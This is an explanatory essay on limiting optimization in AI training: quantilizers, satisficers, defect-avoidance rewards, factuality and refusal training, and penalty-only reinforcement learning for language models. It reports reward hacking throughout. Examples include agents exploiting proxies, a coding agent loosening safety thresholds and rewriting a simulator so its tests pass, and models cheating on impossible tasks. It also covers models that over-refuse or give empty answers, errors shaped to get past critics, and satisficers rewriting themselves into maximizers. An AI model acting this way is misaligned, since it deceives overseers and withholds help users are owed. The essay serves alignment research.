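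Taylor's guarantee assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Ryan Carey (2019) varies that assumption. He splits true performance into the explicit reward and a hidden part that the designer left out, and assumes that human demonstrations lose at most *k* on the hidden part on average. If the hidden part has an upper bound, a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance. If it has only a lower bound, either pure imitation or pure optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If it has neither, only imitation has any guarantee.

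The ceiling matters because hidden benefits can cancel out hidden harms in the average. If half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, the average hidden cost is zero, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 could keep only the harmful half and lose 1,000 every time. If the hidden benefit of any action is at most *m*, Carey's formula with *q* = 0.25 guarantees a hidden loss of at most 4*k* + 3*m*.

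A critic can cause the same problem in code review. Some patches contain extra checks that protect against unusual inputs, and a critic that flags those checks as clutter filters out a benefit it didn't measure. The record-deletion example avoids this problem because it counts only how often one harm occurs, and a frequency cannot be negative.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the agents' reward differed from true performance. He ranked whole recorded attempts by the reward and trained small neural networks to imitate the top half, quarter, tenth or hundredth. For comparison, he trained one agent to imitate all the attempts and another to maximize the reward by reinforcement learning.

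| Environment | Recorded human attempts | Reward the agents received | True performance | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance covered | Much better at *q* = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

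The reward maximizers exploited the reward in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line, the hopping robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers had higher true performance than the maximizers in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation only for the hopping robot with the top 1% of attempts, where the attempts with the most forward lean also happened to be better hops.

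Selecting mildly was much safer than maximizing, but it rarely improved on not selecting at all. The theory also did not predict where quantilization would help, since only Video Pinball met the condition for Taylor's guarantee but quantilization did best in Hopper. Carey suggests that approximation error may be one reason, because his agents learned from samples and only imitated the ideal quantilizer. The top 1% of 380 pinball games gives them only about four games to learn from. His agents were also far simpler than language models, so the results illustrate how the method can succeed or fail but don't estimate its effect in current training.

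### Whether power and danger rise together

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Jermyn notes that language models offer a natural way to build one, by drawing many outputs and returning the best, but he argues that this gains little. Drawing more samples can turn up the work of an exceptionally able biologist, but also that of a deceptive AI imitating one. Both are rare under the base policy, and selection makes both more common. Picking the best of 100 samples also takes 100 times the computation and narrows the choice by only 6.6 bits, where each bit halves the set of options.

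A commenter on his post accepts the tradeoff but says that it misses the purpose of quantilizers, which are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a model of human behavior when the training data is in fact safe and the task needs only light filtering. The commenter also suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid repeated sampling. Training with a defect-avoidance reward achieves something similar, because the developer does the filtering once, during training, and the finished model passes on its first attempt.

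The tradeoff can be calculated exactly for a pass/fail critic. Before training, the base policy in the example produces one undetected catastrophe and 25,000 passing outputs in every 100,000. After training, it produces up to four catastrophes and 100,000 passing outputs. Both cases have at most one catastrophe per 25,000 passing outputs, so someone who was already discarding the failures gets usable outputs faster with no added risk per accepted output. Jermyn is right that danger rises in proportion to power, but a bonus for standout results can make the danger grow much faster than the number of usable outputs.

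### An optimizer with a few bits

A different objection is that a quantilizer is only an optimizer restricted to short messages. If random draws from the base distribution are listed in a fixed order, about one in 1/*q* falls in the top share *q*, so naming one takes roughly log₂(1/*q*) bits. A perfect optimizer that can send only that many bits, plus a constant, could name such a draw and do at least as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base distribution gives each strategy a weight that halves with every extra bit of its description, a quantilizer with a small enough *q* matches the best short strategy. Safety researchers don't generally trust restricting an AI system to short messages, and on this view quantilizers deserve no more trust.

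The second half of the argument depends heavily on the base distribution. If the distribution weights strategies by description length, a harmful strategy with a 20-bit description has a probability of about one in a million, and the bound allows a quantilizer with *q* of one in a million to choose it every time. A distribution of ordinary human work may give the same strategy far less weight. The objection is therefore another reason to require a safe base policy and a moderate *q*. A pass rate of 25% amounts to 2 bits of selection, the four rounds above to 8 bits, and the ten filtered actions to 20 bits.

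### Turning the knob

*Embedded Agency* raises a practical worry: the acceptable level of risk is a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it up, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) can illustrate this. A model has three possible outputs. Two are common, at 49% each, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a hack that appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4. A flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it mostly ranks them sensibly but puts the hack first. Applying quantilizers of different strictness to these numbers gives:

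| Share kept | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Top half | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| Top tenth | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| Top fiftieth | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The reward improves at every step, but true acceptability rises at first and then collapses. A developer who watches only the reward has no reason to stop at the top half.

In a defect-avoidance reward, the critic's standard plays the role of *q*. If the critic passes everything that scores above 0.6, the trained model gives the best output 96% of the time. If the standard rises to 0.63, only the hack passes. Competition or impatience could lead a developer to raise the standard repeatedly, which would have the multiplying effect described above.

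*Embedded Agency* also contains part of an answer, which is to choose the acceptable risk first and derive *q* from it. If the base policy causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 outputs and the developer will tolerate one in 10,000, the risk can grow by a factor of at most 10 in total. The developer could multiply the values of 1/*p* from successive rounds and stop before the product passes 10. This works only if the original risk was estimated accurately and the developer keeps to the limit even if the reward is still improving.

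The survey's other criticism is that a quantilizing agent has no reason to build successors that also quantilize. MIRI's answer to a similar worry is that handing a decision to a maximizer would usually be bizarre under the trusted distribution, so a quantilizer would rarely do it. Delegation is an action like any other, so the bound limits it to at most 1/*q* times its frequency under the base policy. This is reassuring if the base policy almost never delegates, but less so if it is a coding model that routinely writes and runs optimization programs.

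### When limited optimization helps

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives formal support to the idea that an imperfect reward can be useful if a system doesn't pursue it too hard. The paper studies an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a proxy for what its designer wants. The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that is no higher than the level a policy with no information could reach. In one example, the proxy rewards a power company's coding agent for fewer outages and for success in simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass.

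Their first theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about the designer's wishes the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In their simplest case, suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the agent must reach a safe one at least half the time, and no particular outcome is attainable in more than one environment in a million. The proxy then needs at least 4 million bits. They expect realistic requirements to be far larger. The theorem assumes the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. A second version lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them.

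The theorem allows ties in the proxy, so it also covers rewards that are flat at the top. A flat top alone therefore does not protect against a perfectly informed maximizer, which may settle on any of the tied outcomes. In their second main result, Goldilocks' Law, the protection comes from a KL penalty. They use the same objective as in the derivation of π*, and their base policy chooses evenly among the best policies available to someone with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. They prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and optimization pressure does better than that base policy. The result requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies the base policy chooses among turn out to differ in value.

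The theorem only proves existence, so it doesn't identify the right proxy or pressure, guarantee a large improvement, or show that a particular critic will work. A pretrained language model is a very different starting point from an uninformed policy, because it already has enough knowledge to do harm. The theorem's setting also fits a critic that evaluates results, such as test scores, better than one that reads the code itself and flags an edit that disables a safety check.

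Under the formula for π*, more pressure on a pass/fail reward only shifts weight from failing outputs to passing ones. Average true quality therefore changes linearly with the pass rate, from the base policy's average to the average of its passing outputs. If passing outputs are better on average than failing ones, more pressure within a single round raises average true quality. Rewards that rank outputs more finely often behave differently. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which true quality first rose and then fell as optimization continued. A pass/fail reward avoids that decline only while training follows the formula and the critic's standard stays fixed.

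## Does the pressure on the model stop once its work is acceptable?

The pressure stops only when the work is certain to pass. Until then, a model can raise its expected reward by making a pass more likely. It can do better work, but it can also write less, refuse the task or produce flaws that the critic won't find. Training for factual accuracy has produced models that make far fewer errors, and also models that refuse most questions or answer in one word.

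### A flat reward does not limit effort

LessWrong's page *Mild optimization* describes an AI tasked with painting one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so painting more cars adds nothing. Yet a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car still ranks above one with a 0.999 chance. If using more energy always makes success slightly more likely, an AI that maximizes this utility will use all the energy it can reach. It would also turn all available matter into pink cars if that made it even slightly more likely that at least one was pink.

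The same applies to the billing patch. A faster run earns nothing extra, but increasing the patch's chance of passing from 99.9% to 99.99% still raises the expected reward. An agent could therefore rerun the tests a thousand times, add excessive defensive checks or try to influence the reviewer.

A KL penalty weakens this pressure considerably. When the verdict on a plan is uncertain, the formula for π* uses the plan's expected reward. If failing is penalized by 5*b*, raising the chance of passing from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.0045*b* to the expected reward, so training makes the more certain plan only about 0.5% more common relative to the other. Going from 50% to 99% makes it almost 12 times as common. The pressure near certainty returns if the penalty is very large compared with *b*. At 5,000*b*, the step from 99.9% to 99.99% makes the more certain plan 90 times as common. GRPO also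 weakens the pressure, because at such high pass rates almost every group consists entirely of passing outputs.

These calculations describe how training changes the model, not how the trained model plans. If training produced a model that tries to maximize its own reward, its plans during a task would not account for the KL penalty, and the pink-car argument would fully apply.

### Stopping at a set level

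The AI in the pink-car example maximizes a capped utility. A different design accepts any plan that reaches a set level of expected utility, such as a 95% chance of a pink car, and does not look for a better one. This is closer to what Simon meant by satisficing. *Mild optimization* points out that this rule permits a modest plan but does not exclude an extreme one, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also meets the threshold.

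Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer may not stay one. For example, an agent with a target of nine expected paperclips meets its target once it is 90% sure of having built ten. But the expected number of paperclips is at least as high if the agent turns itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which a satisficer sometimes doesn't. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, becoming a maximizer may also be easier than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless the designers manage to ban every version of this self-modification.

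Commenters on the post objected that an agent has no reason to become a maximizer if it already expects to reach its target. The reply was that becoming a maximizer would itself meet the target. That shows only that the rule allows the change, whereas Armstrong's title says the agent wants it.

A commenter called BruceyB then gave a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, ten. As a satisficer she would have to accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she rewrites herself. Others replied that an agent that chooses its whole strategy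 in advance could plan to turn down the nine. It would not need to rewrite itself, but in this case it would act exactly as a maximizer does.

A capped utility and an expected target also fail in different ways. One commenter considers a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. Its expected yield is ten, so an agent content with nine expected paperclips might take it, while an agent whose utility is capped at nine would prefer nine for certain. But the capped agent would keep trying to become more certain that it has nine, and Armstrong imagines it obsessively counting its paperclips. Another participant considers an agent that must keep its expectation above the target after reaching it, and predicts that it would blind itself or switch itself off at that point so that no new evidence could lower its expectation.

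Training with a defect-avoidance reward resembles maximizing the capped utility, because training maximizes the average reward and the reward doesn't include a pass rate that counts as high enough. The developer can set one by ending training when, say, 95% of outputs pass, or by choosing a moderate penalty under which the ideal policy doesn't always pass. Either limit applies during training, however the model itself makes decisions.

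### Saying less

The simplest way for a model to raise its chance of passing is to attempt less. If each factual claim in an answer has an independent 5% chance of containing a defect that the critic detects, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), one with three claims passes 86% of the time, and one with no claims always passes. If the critic doesn't count missing content as a defect, "I don't know" gets the highest expected reward on every question, including those the model could answer well.

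Whether training leads to that result depends on the KL penalty. Suppose the base policy gives ten-claim answers 90% of the time, three-claim answers 9% of the time and answers without claims 1% of the time. Conditioning it on passing changes the mix as follows:

| Answer | Base policy | Conditioned, 5% risk per claim | Conditioned, 50% risk per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims | 90% | 86% | 4% |
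| Three claims | 9% | 12% | 51% |
| No claims | 1% | 2% | 45% |

The model's answers hardly change on subjects it knows well. On subjects where half its claims are wrong, it shortens about half of its answers and declines to answer most of the rest, roughly as a careful person would. Without the KL penalty, always declining would be an optimal policy on both kinds of subject.

A developer can also give credit for sound claims. If a sound claim earns 1 point and a defective one loses 4, a claim that is sound with probability *t* is worth *t* − 4(1 − *t*) = 5*t* − 4 points on average, which is positive only if *t* is above 80%. Ten claims held with 95% confidence are worth 7.5 points in total, three are worth 2.25, and saying nothing is worth zero. A claim held with 75% confidence loses a quarter of a point on average, so the model scores better by leaving it out.

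In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a general rule for setting the penalty for errors. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty must be *t*/(1 − *t*) times the credit for a correct answer, so a 90% threshold requires a penalty nine times the credit. They propose the rule for tests, with the threshold stated in the instructions. A reward that only penalizes defects gives no credit for a sound claim, which puts the threshold at 100%.

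Giving credit for each sound claim means the reward is no longer flat, so a model can raise its score by padding an answer with true statements that nobody needs.

### What factuality rewards did to answers

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested something very close to a defect-avoidance reward. A second language model compared each answer with documents retrieved from the web. The reward was 1 if the second model found no contradiction and 0 if it found any, so "I don't know" received a reward of 1. They used GRPO and a KL penalty to train two openly available models, the larger of which was Qwen3-8B.

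When Qwen3-8B wrote biographies, claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims it dropped were incorrect. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time. The paper's percentages imply that its wrong answers fell from 712 to 268 per thousand questions, while its right answers fell from about 204 to 180. When the prompt required an answer, the model was as accurate as before, so it had not lost the knowledge.

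The trained model's open-ended answers also stayed useful. Its score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges such answers, fell from 54.7 to 53.9. Training instead with a graded score for supported claims lowered it to 42.2.

Part of this success comes from Chen and colleagues' stopping rule. They stopped training whenever a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their general benchmarks, which ruled out large losses of skill in advance. In a separate test with a weak KL penalty, the model did find the easy solution of giving brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.003 prevented this.

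The score for "I don't know" also affects how often the model declines to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) compares two rewards that both score a false answer −1. Refusals quickly fall to almost zero when declining also scores −1, but a meaningful share remains when declining scores 0. With the first reward, an honest refusal and a fabricated answer in the same group score equally, so GRPO cannot favor the refusal.

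Most tests of language models score a refusal as an error. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy however unsure the model is. They asked an openly available model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A developer who selects models by such tests works against the caution that models learn from a defect-avoidance reward.

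Padding appears in the experiments too. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training a model with rewards for factual content alone lowered its win rate against the base model to as low as 36.9%. The model had raised its factual scores with general statements that were true but irrelevant. Adding a reward term for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%, and the answers were also more precise and detailed than the base model's. When detail was weighted more heavily, the model made 88% more factual claims than the base model, but its win rate fell to 45.7%.

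Padding an answer can raise its reward even if the reward never goes above its defect-free level. Chen and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the share of claims that contradicted nothing in the documents. The model responded with correct but less relevant statements, because each one raises that share. One error in ten claims scores 90%, and one in twenty scores 95%. When the critic gives a single verdict on the whole answer, one error fails it at any length, so padding doesn't help.

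Published gains in this field need some caution. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five training methods and could not fully reproduce the results of any. They didn't test the reward that Chen and colleagues used, but they measured refusals and detail as well as accuracy:

- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an error, so answering pays only above 67% confidence. All runs that used the released learning rate or skipped a preparatory stage of supervised training collapsed into refusals.
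- FAITH, which was built around short questions, shrank biographies to an average of 0.4 supported claims, against 12.0 for the untrained model. It still had the highest precision of any method, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model.
- FLAME raised accuracy on the questions the model attempted from 18.1% to 21.5%. It also declined more questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly went from 3.4% to 3.2%.

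A developer who looked only at precision could mistake the changes in FAITH and FLAME for progress. FAITH's supervised training had already used one-word answers as targets, so the rewards are not the only cause of the changes. Amatya and colleagues compared the methods on a single model with 8 billion parameters and trained each method once, so larger models or longer training might give different results.

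They also found padding when they retrained the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* for a tenth of the original number of steps. In that test, 36% of its biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. But the share was no lower for the other methods that gave long answers, so this reward had not visibly made padding worse.

### Refusing instead of helping

A refusal contains nothing dangerous, so a critic that looks only for harmful content will always pass it. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, its policy was to refuse outright any request that sought, or closely resembled, advice for wrongdoing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how a model trained to sort requests this way can both answer too fully and refuse too readily. OpenAI's o3 model answered a technical question about pyrotechnics in full, then refused a reworded question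 asking for the same information.

Yuan and colleagues instead scored each response from 0 to 1 for both safety and helpfulness, and multiplied the two scores. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but earns little, while a refusal that includes reasons and a safe alternative can score well. They compared a model trained this way with one trained on refusals, and intended the two to differ only in this part of training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

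Refusal training rewards correct decisions about when to refuse, so it isn't a pure defect-avoidance reward. But the comparison shows that a model can withhold a lot of help without becoming any safer.

A reward that stops rising once a response is acceptable can also reduce excessive caution. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, criticize methods that limit only the average harm of a model's responses. If any harm score above zero counts as unsafe, two responses that score −10 and 5 meet the limit because their average is −2.5, even though the second is unsafe. The excessive caution of the first offsets the harm in the second. One of the models they started from met the average limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe.

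To fix this, they count every negative harm score as zero, so a safe response earns no extra reward for being even safer. The safety reward therefore only penalizes defects, while a separate reward encourages helpfulness.

### Flaws the critic misses

A model can also pass by producing flaws that the critic doesn't catch. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained with human feedback became more convincing to the people judging them without becoming more correct. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training makes convincing errors more common if they pass and obvious ones fail.

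How serious this is depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose a critic passes every sound output and misses 5% of the flawed ones, and training conditions the base policy on passing:

| Sound outputs under the base policy | Pass rate | Flawed share of passing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 1% | 6% | 83% |

The same critic works well on the easy task but very badly on the hard one, where most of the outputs it passes have flaws it missed.

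The experiment by Chen and colleagues offers some reassurance on factual errors. A different model from the training critic graded the final tests and also found far fewer false claims, so the trained model had not merely learned to make errors that the training critic missed, although the two graders might miss some of the same errors. When the training critic instead rated answers from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that the critic rated highly. Chen and colleagues credit the pass/fail verdict with avoiding this, but it helps only with errors that the critic can recognize.

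Small error rates also add up over a long answer. Amatya and colleagues had two people check 300 claims against an automatic fact-checker's verdicts. Where the two people agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If 3% of accepted claims are wrong and the errors are independent, 26% of ten-claim answers that pass would contain at least one false claim. Because the checker wrongly rejected so many claims, it would also teach the model to leave out true ones.

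Penalizing unfinished work closes off one shortcut, but it can make the model rely more on the other, which is getting flawed work past the critic. Suppose that on the same hard task, the base policy produces sound work 1% of the time, admits that it couldn't finish 5% of the time and produces flawed work the other 94%. If the critic passes honest admissions, they make up 47% of the passing outputs, and work with overlooked flaws makes up 44%. If the critic counts unfinished work as a defect, the share with overlooked flaws rises to 82%. The rule is needed to keep an empty patch from getting the full reward, but on a hard task like this one it nearly doubles the share of passing outputs with overlooked flaws.

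### When full reward is easy to earn

One reply to this worry is that a model that can easily earn the full reward honestly has little to gain by cheating. Suppose a cheat passes the critic with probability *s*, honest work passes with probability *h*, and every failure gets the same penalty. Cheating then has the higher expected reward only if *s* is greater than *h*. If honest work passes 99% of the time, a cheat has to pass more often than that. If the developer can recognize cheating and penalizes it ten times as heavily as an ordinary defect, the cheat has to pass more than 99.9% of the time.

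Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) makes a related argument about AI systems in use. It considers an AI that has acquired an unintended desire for reward, and compares this desire to hunger, which may lead people to steal if they can't get food honestly. In the post's main example, the AI would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with nothing. The developers therefore give it that reward after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and they add a small bonus for good work.

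The bonus has to be small for this to work. Suppose the guaranteed reward is 1, the bonus is 0.05, and an AI caught cheating loses both. An AI that can't earn the bonus honestly gains by cheating only if the chance of being caught is below about 5%. With a bonus of 1, it would gain by cheating whenever that chance is below 50%.

Redwood's guarantee does not depend on the quality of the work, but a model has to earn a defect-avoidance reward. The difference is slight on easy tasks, because almost every honest attempt earns the full reward. On hard tasks, the argument no longer works for a defect-avoidance reward. If honest work passes 30% of the time and all failures are penalized equally, cheating that succeeds 31% of the time earns more on average. Even with the tenfold penalty for failed cheating, cheating earns more once it succeeds more than 93% of the time, or more than 90% on an impossible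 task.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 still cheats on impossible tasks, and sometimes on possible ones. The post proposes training a model so that any cheating it learns comes from a simple desire to score well on the task at hand. When the model is in use, developers would tell it that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does. If it could not get a program to pass its tests, it would then have no reason to fake a pass and could report that it had failed.

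Redwood Research describes several cases in which satisfying a model's desire for a high score would not work. The model may have learned to cheat as a reflex and so keep cheating even when that desire is satisfied. It may not believe that it will get the promised reward. It may also have more ambitious goals that no easily provided reward would satisfy, and those goals could control its behavior once it loses interest in scores. The second post says that experiments are under way but reports no results.

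The most important drawback for the dispute over defect-avoidance rewards is that a satisfied model may put in less effort. Redwood Research suggests that the desire for reward may be what keeps a model working after its code has failed the tests for the tenth time, and a satisfied model might stop there. Redwood expects that a little further training could restore the effort, but warns that a model trained to try very hard may again want success enough to be tempted to cheat. A guaranteed reward is therefore most useful against cheating on hard tasks, where a loss of persistence would also do the most harm.

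## Can a model learn well from penalties alone?

A model can learn a lot from penalties alone if it already gets the right answer fairly often. On competition mathematics, training a model only on its wrong answers has matched standard reinforcement learning. On logic puzzles that the model could rarely solve, the same method did not help, and it made another model produce garbled text.

### Training only on wrong answers

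*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits training on math problems with known answers into two halves. A program gives a reward of +1 if the model's final answer matches the known one and −1 if it doesn't. Positive sample reinforcement uses only the correct answers and makes them more probable, while negative sample reinforcement uses only the incorrect ones and makes them less probable. Zhu and colleagues trained with each half alone and, for comparison, with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network estimates the expected reward.

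They trained two openly available models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with eight attempts per problem. They tested them on MATH's own test problems and on two sets of competition problems. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. To estimate it, they drew *n* attempts per problem, counted the *c* correct ones and averaged this quantity over all problems:

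$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. A problem with 4 correct attempts out of 256 counts as 1.6% solved at pass@1 and 69% solved at pass@64. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, and pass@*k* for a large *k* measures whether the model can still find rare solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored as follows, in percent:

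| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

On MATH, training on penalties alone came within a point of GRPO and PPO at pass@1 and kept the base model's score at pass@256. Training on correct answers alone lost almost six points at pass@256, so the model failed in all 256 attempts on some problems that the base model solves at least once. The AIME differences are less certain because the test has only 30 problems, so the lead of 53.3 over 50.0 is a single problem.

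Qwen3-4B can answer with or without long reasoning, and Zhu and colleagues trained it to answer without it. After training with penalties alone, the model scored 94.0 at pass@1 and 98.0 at pass@64 on MATH, compared with 93.9 and 98.2 after GRPO. Training on correct answers alone did not improve it. But before this training, the model already scored 94.5 and 97.8 when it used long reasoning, so the penalties mostly made an existing ability available without long reasoning.

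All these runs used a flat reward, with every correct answer earning +1. They differed in which samples the model learned from, so they don't compare a flat reward with one that rises with quality, which is the choice at issue for defect-avoidance rewards. Math problems with known answers would also be a poor test of that choice, because a correct final answer leaves little room for a better one. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) did try penalties alone on open-ended medical questions. On one test set, a judge model scored the result 0.544, against 0.783 for training on positive samples alone. But *EAPO* penalized every answer below the group average, so its reward was not flat.

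### One objective, two estimates

In theory, the two halves have the same goal. The positive half maximizes the pass rate *p*, which is the total probability of correct answers, and the negative half minimizes 1 − *p*, the total probability of incorrect answers. With unlimited samples and exact gradients, both would therefore change the model in the same direction. The differences in the table must come from estimating that direction with a few samples, and from details of the algorithm such as repeated updates on the same batch.

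With eight samples, the estimates can differ a lot. Suppose a model always solves a problem but uses an unusual method 5% of the time. That method is missing from 66% of groups of eight (0.95⁸). Training on the correct answers in such a group makes the common methods more likely and the unusual one less likely. Gains in other groups balance these losses on average, but after a run of losses the method may be too rare to appear again. Penalties leave the methods' probabilities unchanged here, because the group contains no wrong answers.

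In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) analyze the same process in standard training, which uses both kinds of samples. They find that training rarely recovers a correct way of reasoning once it has become too uncommon. To counter this, they store varied correct solutions from the base model and train on them again when the model starts to lose them.

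### Where the probability goes

Zhu and colleagues explain their result by looking at single tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. The model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit. Let *y* be a token in a wrong answer, *v* any other token that could have stood in its place, and π the current probabilities. One penalty changes the logits in these proportions:

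$$\Delta z_y \propto -\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto \pi_y\,\pi_v$$

When the answer is correct, the reverse happens. The update raises the sampled token's score and lowers the score of every alternative, including those that would have led to other correct answers.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from these formulas that penalties preserve much of what the model learned before. The factor 1 − π_y is close to zero for a token that the model was almost certain to write, so penalizing a wrong answer does little damage to ordinary grammar. The other tokens gain probability in proportion to what they already have, so probability moves to tokens that the model already found plausible. The updates also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. An entropy bonus, a common method for keeping outputs varied, instead raises the probability of unlikely tokens even when they make no sense.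 In the experiments, the penalty-only model's outputs stayed about as varied as the base model's.

However, the formula protects variety less than it seems to. To keep the ratios between the alternatives fixed, as conditioning the base policy would, all their logits would have to rise by the same amount. Under the formula, the most probable alternative rises most. Suppose a wrong token has a probability of 50% and three sound alternatives have 30%, 15% and 5%. Applying the formula in small steps until the wrong token is down to 1% gives a much narrower result than removing it proportionally:

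| Token | Before | After repeated penalties | With ratios kept fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Sound, most common | 30% | 88% | 59% |
| Sound, less common | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Sound, rare | 5% | 2% | 10% |

Zhu and colleagues probably saw little of this narrowing because their penalty-only training didn't go far enough to cause much. Their method raised the share of correct answers during training less than the other methods did.

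Penalizing a token that was already unlikely can narrow the outputs even faster. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the squeezing effect in *SPS*. Zhu and colleagues used training code that divides each token's probability by its value before the update. This removes the factor π_y from the formulas, so even a very unlikely token can cause a full-sized update. Suppose one token has a probability of 80%, two sound alternatives have about 10% each, and the model writes a wrong token that had a 0.1% probability. One large penalty (a step size of 1) raises the leading token to 89% and cuts the alternatives to about 5.5% each, although the penalized token had almost no probability to lose. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the effect gets worse as the penalized output becomes less likely.

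An experiment in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this account. Strengthening the penalties on the least probable tokens in wrong answers made the model's outputs less varied, while strengthening them on the most probable tokens made the outputs more varied.

A penalty on a whole answer also falls on its sound steps. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines agents that look up information before answering, and finds that some wrong attempts are almost identical to correct ones for long stretches. Penalizing these wrong attempts also discourages the steps that correct ones need. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalties within GRPO can leave correct answers barely more probable,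 or even less probable, than before. A critic that identifies the faulty line might reduce this problem if training penalizes only that line.

### Penalties as the larger share

Zhu and colleagues found that the penalty-only model got noticeably worse after several hundred training steps, so they recommend keeping a small reward for correct answers. Their method, Weighted-REINFORCE, keeps the penalties at full strength and multiplies the reward for correct answers by 0.1, and it did not show this decline. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way matched PPO with one attempt per problem (76.6 at pass@1) and stayed close to the base model with 256 attempts (96.7 at pass@256).

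Tang and colleagues tested the weighted method on three models. On each, it beat GRPO by two to three points, averaged over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. When they tried different weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best setting gave correct answers half the weight of wrong ones, five times the relative weight that Zhu and colleagues chose. *NGRPO* (2025) also reports that fixed heavy penalties can easily make training collapse.

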